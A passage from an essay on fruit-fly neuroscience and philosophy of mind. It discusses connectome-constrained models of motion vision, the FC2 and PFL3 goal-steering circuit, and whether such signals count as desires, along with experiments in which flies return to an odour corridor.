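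To find out what the training contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues gave the same wiring random values and trained only the decoder. These models still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but did poorly on direction. Training also did not make up for a cruder map that recorded connections between cell types but not between individual cells. The wiring and its signs were therefore enough to predict contrast preference, but the direction results required detailed wiring and an assumed task.

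It is less clear how far the method extends beyond the optic lobe. Lappalainen and colleagues tried it on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew every neuron's true activity. When each network had 10 per cent of its possible connections, the reconstructed activity correlated with the true activity at 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation was only 0.38, though adding noisy estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9. One referee in the *Peer Review File* doubted the comparison because, although a neuron's connections can identify it in a sparse network, there may be no fact about which neurons correspond across dense networks.

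### What good performance did not settle

Among the 50 models, those that estimated optic flow better also had more realistic direction selectivity in T4 neurons, the similar T5 neurons and their inputs. The correlation was 0.60, so task performance accounts for roughly a third of the variation in realism. Task performance is therefore useful for ranking models, but a model that performs well may not work as the fly does.

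The T4c subtype shows the difficulty. Real T4c neurons prefer upward motion. Their simulated counterparts preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. Liu (2026) reports in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a network that always outputs no motion has an error of 5.77, so the difference between the first two groups is only about 4 per cent of the reduction in error from training. Liu also recomputed the errors of the published models and got values that differed from the stored ones by 0.07 on average, several times the difference between those two groups.

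In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Selecting the models that matched the recorded preference of T4c for upward motion therefore also selected the correct responses for Mi4 and Mi9, which the task had not determined. Recording from A determines D's preference in the small example in much the same way.

Others have since found the ranking by task error less dependable than it first looked. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reports that when such models were retrained under nominally identical conditions, the groups with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings, and slight changes in performance could reorder the groups. Dhawan silenced T4 and T5 in the 50 original models and tested their motion estimates on eight clips. In 40 models, the estimates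 still worked on at most two clips. In the other ten, they worked on three or more, so those models must have been getting some motion information from outside T4 and T5.

The task also does not require a network that resembles a fly's brain. Dhawan trained ordinary image-processing networks with the same number of parameters as the fly models, and they estimated optic flow slightly better than the ten best fly models, though the two kinds of network may not have trained on the same clips. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that even networks of the same general kind can perform a task equally well while working very differently inside.

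### Marr's levels and the argument from function

David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines, proposed in *Vision* (1982) that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr thought that studying neurons alone could not explain perception, just as studying feathers alone could not explain bird flight.

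A connectome gives part of the implementation, while the claim that a circuit estimates motion belongs to the computational level. The optic lobe model combines fast excitation with delayed inhibition, which is a procedure at the algorithmic level. This procedure emerged from the wiring and the task and was not specified in advance.

This suggests an argument for keeping talk of purposes in neuroscience. The wiring alone didn't determine whether T4 responds to direction, since random values gave the wrong result. Adding a claim about what the circuit is for led to many correct predictions about individual neurons. That claim must therefore contain information about the mechanism that the connectome lacks, and an explanation that omits the claim loses that information. If the same is true of other circuits, neuroscientists will need to talk about purposes to understand mechanisms, though describing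 the mechanisms was supposed to make such talk unnecessary.

The argument correctly describes how these researchers reached their predictions. A referee objected to an earlier abstract's claim to predict neural activity from measurements of connectivity alone, because the models also used knowledge of the computation. The published abstract claims only to predict activity "underlying a specified neural computation".

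It is less clear how specific the claim about function has to be. Another referee asked what would happen if the researchers trained the network to detect colour or shape instead. *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018) gives a partial answer. It describes an earlier model that learned to track objects in natural videos and also recovered known preferences for orientation and direction. Tracking and optic flow both involve movement, so perhaps the modellers only needed to assume that the circuit helps the fly deal with moving things.

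### A substitute for missing measurements

Someone who expects the mechanism to be enough of an explanation can reply that the modellers used the task to fit 734 quantities for which they lacked measurements. If experimenters had measured them, a computer could have run the equations directly, and nobody would have needed to mention motion.

The T4c result supports this reply, since one measurement did what the task could not. *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* goes further and recovers both the connections and the dynamics of a simulated fly visual system from its activity. But that activity came from Lappalainen and colleagues' trained models, in which every neuron could be recorded. Recovering a circuit from a real brain is harder. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has yet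 captured every spike of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. They add that passive recordings often don't determine a model's parameters, so experimenters also need to disturb the neurons and watch what changes. These practical obstacles don't make the task indispensable in principle.

An assumed task can also lead modellers to the wrong values, so a measurement should take precedence when the two disagree. Liu built a model of the adult fly's learning centre and varied seven unmeasured quantities, including the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. Most settings at which the model learned well had a low share. Imaging of real flies implies about 44 per cent, and when Liu tried shares around that figure, the model met the learning criterion in only 1 of 120 settings. Real flies do learn, so the model probably lacks something. But a modeller who had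 tuned it until it learned would have settled on values inconsistent with the imaging and might never have noticed the fault.

A claim about function can also be a conclusion drawn from the wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) started from the wiring of six cell types in the optic lobe and predicted that they detect the orientation of edges and serve the perception of form. Experiments have yet to test this prediction. It also didn't come from the wiring diagram alone, because Seung relied on what vision scientists know about the use of orientation detectors.

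The reply is convincing about prediction, but even a full set of measurements wouldn't explain why the mechanism is built as it is. Suppose somebody finds a broken clock with a gear missing. If they know it was a clock, they can work out how many teeth the gear must have had. If they found the gear, they could count its teeth and predict the device's movements without knowing what it was for, but the count wouldn't explain why the gear has that number of teeth. Similarly, measured time constants would show that T4's inputs differ in speed, but not why flies have inputs that differ in this way. Natural selection for motion vision is a plausible answer. So even when the claim about function is no longer needed for prediction, it still explains the origin of the mechanism, though not how the mechanism moves the fly.

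### A function is not yet a belief

The other reply accepts that function matters but denies that this helps belief-desire explanation. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. On an influential account developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, this is because pumping led natural selection to preserve hearts. A heart has this function without representing blood or wanting it to circulate. A belief needs more than a function because it has intentional content, meaning that it is about something. Detecting motion might be a function of T4 in the same sense that pumping is a function of the heart.

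The comparison with hearts is a little unfair, since a motion detector carries information about the world and a heart doesn't. A motion detector can also respond to motion that isn't there. Agrochao and colleagues (2020), whose experiment Dhawan describes, held flies in place and showed them a stationary pattern whose brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops sharply. The flies turned as though the pattern were moving, and turned much less when the experimenters silenced T4 and T5. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On that view, the flies' motion signal misrepresents a still pattern as moving, and function and content are more closely connected than the reply suggests.

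But even Dretske did not think that an inherited signal of this kind is a belief. What it indicates may explain why selection gave flies this wiring, but he thought a belief must get its influence over behaviour from the individual's own learning. The signal also fails the test of recombination, since nothing in these experiments suggests that the fly combines "the scene is moving left" with different goals to produce different actions. A rule that turns the fly in the direction of apparent motion would account for the results.

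The optic lobe models are poor evidence about content. They have no body or needs, and they don't act on the motion they detect. Researchers use a decoder to turn the models' activity into an estimate of optic flow, but flies have no such decoder. Its success shows that the activity contains the information, not that anything in a fly uses it as a representation. The models also don't share the fly's mistake of detecting motion in the stationary pattern. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would report motion in the direction that flies turn, but only three did for each version of the pattern, and none did for both. Training the networks to detect motion accurately may have removed the error that makes the fly's signal look like a representation, although Dhawan's experiments don't establish that this was the cause.

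If both replies are accepted, the case supports explanation by biological function alongside explanation by mechanism. At present, a hypothesis about function helps researchers predict neural activity that they cannot predict from the connectome alone. Once measurement is complete, the hypothesis would still help explain why the mechanism is as it is. None of this requires the fly to believe or want anything, and an animal could have excellent motion detectors while responding to their signals by fixed rules.

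The same method could support a claim about what a fly wants. Modellers would have to assume that a circuit steers the fly towards a goal, fit the circuit's unknown values on that assumption, and predict the activity of neurons they had not used in the fitting. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a model with the same wiring trained to follow a simple stimulus-response rule.

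## The goal-direction signal in the fly's steering circuit

A fly that is pushed off course can correct itself by comparing the direction it faces with the direction it was keeping to, and turning to reduce the difference. In 2024, two laboratories described the circuit in the fly's brain that makes this comparison. EPG neurons encode the fly's heading, FC2 neurons encode a direction to steer towards, and PFL3 neurons compare the two and drive turns. The FC2 signal is a better candidate for a desire than anything in the circuits for feeding or for responding to an air puff, because it appears to encode a goal separately from the present stimulus.

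These neurons belong to the central complex, a set of structures in the middle of the insect brain. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) mapped its roughly 3,000 neurons and argued that the wiring of its output cells was well suited to steering towards a goal. But wiring alone could not show whether a living fly has a goal direction, or what that direction is.

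### A fly on a ball

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, fixed each fly in place under a microscope and let it walk on an 8-millimetre foam ball floating on air. ("Allocentric" directions are relative to the world, like north, and "egocentric" ones are relative to the body, like left.) A curved screen around the fly showed a single bright bar. A camera tracked the ball, and whenever the fly turned, a computer moved the bar sideways by the same angle. Walking forwards did not bring the bar closer, so it behaved like a distant landmark such as the sun.

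A warm, hungry fly in this apparatus often walks for hundreds of body lengths at a constant angle to the bar, a behavior called menotaxis. The angle seems arbitrary and differs from fly to fly, so a rule such as "turn towards the bar" doesn't explain it. Nor does "keep going straight", because if the experimenters suddenly move the bar, the fly will often turn until the bar is back at the old angle.

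The researchers had to infer each fly's goal from its behaviour. They selected stretches in which the fly travelled more than 200 millimetres without straying more than 25 millimetres from a straight line, and took its mean heading on each stretch as the goal. A goal defined this way only summarises where the fly went. To show that the fly's brain encodes a goal, they needed to find a signal that kept indicating this direction when the fly faced another.

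### The heading signal moves and the goal signal stays

EPG neurons fill a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. At any moment one patch of the ring, called the "bump", is active, and it moves round the ring as the fly turns. The bump tracks the fly's heading like a compass needle, but the position that corresponds to a given heading differs between flies. When a visual landmark such as a bar is straight ahead, the bump might be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another.

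FC2 neurons are arranged in columns across a different structure, the fan-shaped body. They also have a bump, which moves left and right across the columns. While a fly walks steadily, both bumps stay roughly where they are, so either could be tracking the heading or the goal. To test which bump tracks the heading, Mussells Pires and colleagues abruptly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, which had the same effect as rotating the fly. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees and the FC2 bump did not measurably move.

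These averages come from 14 trials in five flies for EPG and 17 trials in seven flies for FC2. The researchers analysed only 7 per cent of all trials, mainly because they required the fly to have been walking straight beforehand and to turn back to its old heading afterwards. These requirements help ensure that the fly's goal has not changed, but they could also favour the expected result. When the researchers dropped both requirements, they could use 59 per cent of trials, and the results were generally the same.

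FC2 neurons might also keep a slow running average of where the fly has been heading. Such an average would hardly change in two seconds, so it would pass this test without being a goal. The FC2 bump can move quickly at other times, which counts against this explanation, but moving the bump artificially provides better evidence.

### Moving the bump with a laser

Mussells Pires and colleagues bred flies with a light-sensitive protein in their FC2 neurons. They used a laser to activate one patch of the fan-shaped body for 30 seconds and, after a minute's break, another patch about half the structure's width away. If the full width represents a full circle of directions, the two patches should send the fly in nearly opposite directions. In 16 flies, the headings during activation of the two patches were 166 degrees apart on average, close to the 173 degrees predicted from the laser's exact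 positions. Ten control flies without the protein did not switch headings this way.

Flies that started further from the heading took longer to reach it, and flies walked faster once they faced it, so the laser did more than trigger a turn. The heading for a given patch, measured relative to the bar, differed from fly to fly, as expected if FC2 neurons use the same fly-specific mapping of headings as the EPG compass. Activating one patch also reduced activity in the others, especially in those furthest away, which may be how the circuit keeps a fly to one goal at a time.

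The experiment shows that FC2 activity can set a fly's direction. It doesn't show that FC2 neurons are necessary for this, because the researchers silenced EPG and PFL3 neurons but not FC2 neurons. The fan-shaped body also contains dozens of other cell types whose shape is suitable for encoding a goal.

### The cells that compare heading with goal

A fly has 24 PFL3 cells. They receive the heading signal in one structure, the protocerebral bridge, and the goal signal in another, the fan-shaped body. Half send their output to the left side of the brain and half to the right, and on each side they contact descending neurons that steer the legs.

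Mussells Pires and colleagues recorded from single PFL3 cells with electrodes and found that each cell has a preferred heading, but its response also depends on the fly's goal direction. A left-projecting cell responded most strongly when the goal was about 50 to 70 degrees to the left of the cell's preferred heading. The same cell could therefore respond differently to the same view of the bar if the fly's goal changed. A model with five fitted numbers accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the averaged responses, but only about 30 per cent of the variation from one fiftieth of a second to the next, probably because the timing of individual spikes is partly random.

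The output of PFL3 cells predicts the fly's turns. When activity on the right rose above activity on the left, the fly turned right about a tenth of a second later. Activating PFL3 cells on one side made the fly turn to that side in 92 per cent of trials. Activating PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different connections, had no such effect.

Silencing the cells was harder, because the available genetic tools reached only about ten of the 24. A fly with ten cells silenced can still hold some directions, and in menotaxis it could choose one of those. So the researchers devised a task in which they set the direction themselves. Air blew from one of six directions relative to the bar for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into the wind. The air then stopped and the bar jumped by 180 degrees, so a fly that kept walking straight would be going the wrong way. Normal flies typically turned back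 to the direction the wind had come from, relative to the bar.

Flies with silenced EPG neurons turned into the wind while it was blowing but did not return to its direction afterwards. A fly can turn into a wind it feels by a simple rule, such as turning left when air hits its left side, but it seems to need these compass neurons to return to a direction it only remembers. Flies with some PFL3 cells silenced held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than controls, which is about what the researchers' model predicts for the loss of 7 to 17 cells. The effect was small, though, and was not statistically significant with every genetic line and silencing method.

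### Why the turning signal is a sine

The circuit's wiring explains how it can turn two directions relative to the world into a command to turn left or right. Let *H* be the fly's heading and *G* its goal, with angles increasing clockwise. Each column of the fan-shaped body has a preferred goal direction, *φ*, and contains one PFL3 cell that projects to the right and one that projects to the left. Both receive the same goal input, whose strength relative to the heading input is *d*. Their heading inputs are copies of the compass signal, shifted by the same angle *s* in opposite directions:

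right cell: cos(*H* − *φ* + *s*) + *d* cos(*G* − *φ*)

left cell: cos(*H* − *φ* − *s*) + *d* cos(*G* − *φ*)

For the circuit to steer, the cells have to respond nonlinearly to these sums. If they merely passed the sums on, the total on each side would be zero whatever the fly was doing, because the inputs to opposite columns cancel. The easiest case to work out is when each cell squares its input.

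Squaring the right cell's input gives cos²(*H* − *φ* + *s*), *d*² cos²(*G* − *φ*), and a product of the two cosines, 2*d* cos(*H* − *φ* + *s*) cos(*G* − *φ*). Averaged over evenly spaced columns, the squared terms come to 1/2 and *d*²/2, whatever the heading and goal. The product comes to *d* cos(*H* − *G* + *s*), which does depend on how the heading relates to the goal. The left side works in the same way, so the average outputs are

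*R* = (1 + *d*²)/2 + *d* cos(*H* − *G* + *s*)

*L* = (1 + *d*²)/2 + *d* cos(*H* − *G* − *s*)

and the difference between them is

*R* − *L* = 2*d* sin *s* · sin(*G* − *H*)

A positive difference turns the fly right and a negative one turns it left. The turning signal is proportional to the sine of the angle from the fly's heading to its goal.

The table gives the outputs for four errors. It uses 1 for *d* and 67.5 degrees for *s*, the values in a similar model from *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the output of a related cell type, PFL2, calculated the same way but with the heading copy shifted by 180 degrees.

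| Position of the goal | Right PFL3 | Left PFL3 | Right minus left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight ahead | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° to the right | 1.99 | 0.39 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| 170° to the right | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.98 |
| directly behind (180°) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 2.00 |

When the goal is 60 degrees to the right, the right-hand cells are far more active than the left-hand ones, and the command to turn right is 87 per cent of the circuit's maximum.

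Real neurons don't square their inputs, since a squaring cell would fire vigorously in response to strong inhibition. But with an even number of columns, the inputs to opposite columns are equal and opposite, so cells that squared positive inputs and ignored negative ones would give exactly half of each total, and the turning signal would keep its sine shape. The curve that Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted to their recordings is close to zero for low inputs and then bends upwards into a straight line, and it also produces a turning signal with the shape of a sine.

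The size of the shift is less certain. The average shift calculated from the connectome is 67.5 degrees, though Westeinde and colleagues note that earlier analyses put it at 90. Individual cells have shifts of 52.5, 67.5 or 82.5 degrees, based on the angles that Mussells Pires and colleagues assigned to them. The value that best fitted the electrode recordings was only 48 degrees. The researchers suggest that errors in estimating each cell's preferred heading could explain the gap. When they imaged the outputs of the PFL3 cells, activity on each side peaked about 70 degrees from the goal, which is closer to the connectome average.

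This disagreement hardly affects the heading the fly settles on. In the equation, the shift changes only the strength of the turn, and a shift of 48 degrees produces 80 per cent of the turning signal produced by 67.5 degrees. An imbalance between the two sides would matter more, because if the shift were ten degrees larger on one side, the fly would settle five degrees away from its goal. The wiring seems to prevent this, because the differences between individual cells almost exactly cancel. In the full model, the difference between the goal and the heading at which the fly stops turning has a standard deviation of only 0.06 degrees.

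### Facing directly away from the goal

When the goal is directly behind the fly, the PFL3 signals on the two sides are equal, just as they are when the fly faces its goal. Engineers call this false nulling, because a steering device may come to rest pointing the wrong way. The fly would not keep this heading for long, since any slight deviation makes it turn further in the same direction. It would turn slowly at first, because the turning signal at an error of 170 degrees is only a fifth of its size at 60 degrees.

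Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly when they face away from their goal. When the bar jumped by 180 degrees, the flies turned at least as fast as when it jumped by 90. The researchers attribute this to the PFL2 cells, whose output is lowest when the fly faces its goal and highest when it faces directly away. Imaging confirmed this pattern. When they activated PFL2 cells artificially, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been walking forwards stepped backwards.

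Each PFL2 cell sends its output to both sides of the brain. In the model, PFL2 cells excite a pair of steering neurons that also receive input from PFL3 cells. These neurons respond more steeply the more excited they already are, so equal excitation on both sides magnifies any difference between them. If the goal is exactly behind the fly, there is no difference to magnify, and random fluctuations determine which way it turns. This arrangement makes the fly steer strongly when it is far off course and gently when it is nearly on course, which reduces overshooting.

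Flies also vary in how strongly they steer. In Westeinde and colleagues' recordings, only 157 of 701 jumps of 90 degrees and 91 of 624 jumps of 180 degrees met the criteria for a correction. The voltage of the PFL2 and PFL3 cells changed more after jumps that flies corrected while holding a steady course than after jumps they ignored while wandering. This change came before the turn, so the turn did not cause it. Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain can strengthen or weaken the inputs to these cells, so that the fly pursues the same goal with more or less vigour. Desires also vary in strength independently of what they are for.

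### A bearing kept for days

The bouts of menotaxis in these experiments lasted minutes. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint, *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, that they kept flies on similar balls for seven to ten days. Each fly received drops of sugar solution if it walked enough. Only 26 of the 81 flies survived for a week; most of the others walked too little and starved. The survivors walked between a few hundred metres and more than a kilometre.

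Many of the flies made progress in one overall direction. They strayed from it more than flies do in short experiments, sometimes for half a day, and at least one changed direction on the fifth day. But after the first two days, a fly's direction on a given day was closer to its own earlier direction than to that of a randomly chosen fly. The flies repeatedly corrected for rotations of the scene. Without the bar they walked in circles, yet after a twelve-hour night without it they resumed the same direction in the morning. The survivors had to walk for their food, which might have selected unusually determined walkers, but flies that received sugar on a timer behaved much the same.

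Weisman and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show which neurons stored the bearing. Continuous activity in FC2 neurons probably didn't store it, because the flies stood still 69 per cent of the time, and Mussells Pires and colleagues had found that FC2 activity falls as a fly slows down. They had also seen the FC2 bump drift for a while when the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, and they caution that FC2 neurons may transmit the goal without storing it. The memory could be in the strength of the synapses onto FC2 neurons, or in a molecular change inside them that calcium imaging doesn't detect.

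Philosophers make a similar distinction between standing and occurrent desires. Someone asleep may still want to visit Lisbon, but the desire affects what they do only when something activates it. If Mussells Pires and colleagues' suggestion is right, the fly's standing goal might be a pattern of synaptic strengths, and FC2 activity would be the form that goal takes while the fly walks. In that case, a connectome would show how any goal steers the fly, but probably not which way the fly had been going.

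### What makes the signal about a direction

Neuroscientists call FC2 activity a goal signal because it matches the direction in which flies steer and can change that direction. Philosophers usually require more before they say that a state represents something. A desire's content is directive, meaning that it specifies how things are to be and not how they are.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan explains a signal's content by the job of whatever uses it, where a job is a function that natural selection preserved. A signal is descriptive if its users can do their job in the normal way only when some condition holds, and directive if their job is to bring the condition about. PFL3 cells and the steering neurons after them use both the EPG and the FC2 signals. They can steer correctly only if the EPG bump matches the fly's actual heading, so the EPG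 signal is descriptive. They turn the fly until it faces the direction set by the FC2 bump, so the FC2 signal is directive. During the two seconds when the experimenters held the bar out of place, the FC2 signal was unsatisfied, as a desire can be, rather than false.

Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, reach a similar conclusion from their rules for building these circuits. Under these rules, the direction a goal neuron represents depends on which left and right steering neurons it feeds. In the simplest case, it is the midpoint of those neurons' preferred directions. Someone who studied only the goal neuron's inputs could not work out the direction it represents. They also built an irregular circuit with four compass neurons, five steering neurons and three goal neurons. It could follow a changing goal, although its wiring looks nothing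 like the fly's.

Selection did not favour flies that kept a blue bar at some particular angle, so Millikan's theory has to explain how a signal can have a function that no ancestor's signal had. She answers that selection can favour a general way of matching signals to outcomes. A bee's dance may direct other bees to a patch of flowers that no bee has visited before, because such dances have a regular relation to places. In the same way, a new position of the FC2 bump can direct a fly to a new heading. This applies even when a laser puts the bump there, though the goal then serves the experimenter's purposes and not the fly's.

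In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that representations help to explain how a system reliably achieves certain outcomes. The system must be able to reach these outcomes from different starting points and despite disturbances, and a process such as natural selection or learning must have stabilised them. The system must also achieve them by using relations between its internal states and the world. Flies seem to meet the requirement of coping with different starting points and disturbances, because they return to their bearing after jumps in either direction. The comparison of the two bumps is a clear example of using relations between internal states and the world, because the distance between two positions in the brain corresponds to the angle between two directions in the world.

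The claim about selection is harder to check in a fly walking on a ball, because the fly doesn't travel anywhere. Weisman and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers released tens of thousands of flies in a desert and later caught a few about 15 kilometres away. Holding a bearing would help a fly leave a place without food or water, so selection plausibly favoured this ability. If so, FC2 activity meets Shea's conditions fairly well. FC2 activity would also help to explain failures, since a fly whose FC2 bump has drifted will walk steadily in the wrong direction.

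William Ramsey sets a stricter standard in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argues that scientists often call a state a representation when it is only one link in a chain of causes. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, but it would be odd to say that it represents the trigger's position. Ramsey asks what a state does as a representation that it would not do as an ordinary cause. He accepts, for example, that the elements of a map or model are representations when a system uses them in place of the things they stand for.

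The FC2 bump plausibly plays this role. The same bump produces a left turn, a right turn or no turn, depending on the fly's heading, and the same column stands for different directions in different flies. The bump directs a fly to a particular heading only because its position is in the same frame of reference as the EPG compass. A neuroscientist could avoid the word "goal" and refer only to the positions of the two bumps, but to explain why a fly ends up facing a certain way relative to the bar, they would still have to mention how positions in the brain correspond to directions in the world.

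### A set point or a desire

A sceptic can accept that FC2 activity represents a direction and still compare it to a thermostat's set point, since the steering circuit and the thermostat both act on the difference between a current value and a target. Westeinde and colleagues similarly liken the circuit to a servomechanism, a device engineers use to keep something pointing at a target.

Unlike the feeding reflex, the steering circuit can recombine its signals for heading and goal, so a fly can turn the right way for a pairing it has never met. Millikan thought that the simplest animal signals describe and direct at once, as a hen's food call means both that there is food and that her chicks should come. A creature with separate descriptive and directive states needs some way of combining them, which in people is practical reasoning. The fly has separate states and combines them by comparison.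 But a thermostat can also handle any pairing of temperature and target, because subtraction works for any two numbers. Recombination therefore rules out a list of stimulus-response rules but doesn't by itself show that something has desires.

Unlike a simple thermostat, the fly sets its own target. In the wind task, it adopted a direction from its own experience and kept to it after the wind had gone. This is a difference of degree, since a programmable thermostat can learn a household's habits. It would be more significant if the fly could pursue the same goal by different means, as a person who wants to go north will walk, or swim if there is a river in the way. Hulse and colleagues note that flies hold arbitrary headings in flight as well as on foot. If experiments showed that a bearing adopted while walking also guides the same fly in flight, and that FC2 neurons carry it in both cases,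 then the signal would encode a goal for the whole animal rather than just a setting for its legs.

The signal also shares control of the legs with simpler ones. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that DNa02, a descending neuron that PFL3 cells contact directly, also receives steering signals driven by smell and temperature. A turn may therefore result from a goal, a reflex or both, and watching it will not always show which. Recordings from FC2 are useful for testing belief-desire explanations because they can show whether a direction independent of the present stimulus was involved in a particular turn.

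If the fly was steering toward a goal, the mechanistic explanation of the turn doesn't do away with that goal. The goal direction, *G*, appears in the equation for turning, and a model without it could not predict which way a fly at a given heading would turn. "The fly turned left because it was facing too far to the right of where it was going" is a compressed but accurate description of the circuit. Knowing the neurons makes this explanation more credible, because it might otherwise have been only a convenient summary of the fly's path.

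But FC2 activity resembles an intention more than a desire. A person who walks north to buy milk desires the milk, and intends to go north in order to get it. FC2 activity specifies which way to go but not what is there, and if the fly learned that the direction led nowhere useful, some other part of the brain would have to change the signal. Hunger and heat make flies more likely to walk on the ball, but neither seems to determine the bearing they choose.

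A desire in the fuller sense would require a need to select the bearing using something the fly had learned. Hunger, for example, might move the FC2 bump towards a place where the fly had found sugar. The wiring would allow this, since Hulse and colleagues found connections between the fan-shaped body and the brain's learning centre. Menotaxis is a poor place to look for it, because no bearing gets the fly any food. Researchers have also recorded from FC2 during odour tracking, which is more promising because the direction leads to something a hungry fly could want.

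## Returning to a lost odour as a test of a remembered goal against a reflex

Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, studied what a starved fly does after it walks out of the smell of vinegar. They conclude that the fly remembers the direction back into the smell, and that the FC2 goal signal points in this direction before the fly turns. An older account explains odour tracking without memory, and the two accounts predict different paths.

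### Surging and searching, or remembering

Odour drifts downwind from its source in a plume. An insect can tell from a whiff that there is a source but not where it is, so it also uses the wind. On the reflex account, smelling an attractive odour makes an insect surge upwind, and losing the odour makes it cast, or move from side to side across the wind, until it meets the plume again. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* (Steele, Lanz and Nagel, 2023) describes versions of this in moths, mosquitoes and flying flies, and reports that walking flies search locally in no particular direction once the odour has gone. Neither casting nor local search requires the insect to store any information about where the plume was.

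The rival account is that the fly stores the direction it was walking when it entered the odour, and walks that way again after leaving it. The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly when an experimenter can put the odour anywhere.

| Odour corridor | If flies only surge and search | If flies remember the way back |
|---|---|---|
| runs along the wind | returns are no more direct than departures | returns are more direct than departures |
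| runs at right angles to the wind | surging takes them out on the upwind side, and casting runs parallel to the edge | they walk downwind to the edge |
| jumps away whenever the fly leaves | they search near the place where they lost it | they walk on in the old direction until they meet it |
| vanishes while the fly is outside | they search locally or drift upwind | they keep to the old return direction |

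### A corridor of vinegar

Researchers can't tell exactly what a fly smells at each moment in an open room. Siliciano and colleagues solved this with a virtual corridor of odour. The fly walked on a floating ball, as in the menotaxis experiments, but in complete darkness and with a nozzle blowing air at its antennae. The nozzle rotated as the fly turned, so the wind always seemed to come from the same direction. A computer mixed apple cider vinegar into the air whenever the fly's virtual position was inside the corridor, which was usually 50 millimetres wide and a metre long. All the flies had gone 16 to 24 hours without food.

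When the corridor ran along the wind, the 40 flies zigzagged up one edge instead of staying inside it, as surging would suggest. A fly that entered the odour turned and left after about five seconds on average, wandered outside, and came back to the same edge. It crossed to the other side in fewer than 4 per cent of bouts. Some excursions took a fly hundreds of millimetres away and lasted tens of seconds, yet the path back was shorter than the path out and met the edge at close to a right angle.

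A fly wandering at random will eventually hit a long corridor of odour, so the researchers simulated flies without memory for comparison. They cut the real flies' paths outside the odour into straight runs and turns, then built artificial paths by drawing from these at random. The simulated flies usually got back, but by much longer routes, and their return legs were as long as their outward legs. Adding the real flies' tendency to drift upwind did not make them efficient. This is good evidence against aimless wandering but weaker evidence against casting, because an insect that sweeps back and forth across the wind should also find a corridor that runs along it.

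Flies' returns to tilted corridors are evidence against casting as the explanation. Twenty-one flies tracked a corridor at 45 degrees to the wind and 20 tracked one at 90 degrees. In the 90-degree corridor, flies nearly always left on the upwind side and could get back only by walking downwind, against their usual tendency, which they did repeatedly over hundreds of millimetres. Artificial flies with an upwind drift strayed far from the tilted corridors and often never returned. A fixed rule about which way to walk after losing an odour would not explain the returns either, because the direction that works for one corridor fails for another.

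In another version, with 24 flies, the corridor moved 20 millimetres further away each time a fly left it. The flies walked further and still found it. Finally, the researchers let flies track the odour for ten minutes and then removed it during an excursion. The flies kept walking in the direction that had previously taken them back, and ended up hundreds of millimetres from where they had last met the odour. Before they first met the corridor, the same flies had mostly headed upwind. The groups were small, with 12 flies for the corridor along the wind, 11 for the 45-degree one and six for the 90-degree one, but it is hard to see how a reflex that depends on present wind and odour could produce this result.

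### How quickly the remembered direction changes

A more elaborate reflex might still explain some of these paths, such as turning by a fixed angle from the heading at which the fly left the odour. To test whether flies learn the return direction, Siliciano and colleagues had them track a corridor slanting 45 degrees one way and then gave them one slanting the other way. Most flies kept heading in the old return direction and rarely met the second corridor. Other flies had a training session between the two corridors, in which there was no corridor and odour came on when the fly happened to walk in the direction it would need for the second one. A single session significantly improved tracking, while training in the old direction had no effect. The trained flies also had to enter the second corridor at the trained heading before the test could begin, which in effect gave them a second lesson.

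The researchers fitted a simple rule to the flies' paths. The memory is an arrow, **m**, and each time the fly enters the odour the rule updates it:

**m** ← 0.727 **m** + 0.437 **v**

Here **v** is an arrow of length one in the direction the fly was walking as it entered, **m** is in millimetres per second, and the numbers are for an average fly. While the fly is returning, **m** pulls it in the stored direction, with a lot of random variation. If a fly keeps entering at the same heading, the pull settles at 0.437 / (1 − 0.727), or 1.6 millimetres per second. If it then starts entering from the mirror-image direction, the sideways part of the pull almost disappears after two entries and reverses at the third. Real flies seem to learn even faster. A simulated fly without this memory tracked worse at every corridor angle.

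The researchers also tested what happened when a fly's walking no longer affected what it smelled. They recorded the sequence of odour pulses a fly received in a 90-degree corridor, then replayed it to the same fly regardless of where it went. Within a few encounters, the fly's downwind bias faded and it drifted back towards the upwind heading of an inexperienced fly.

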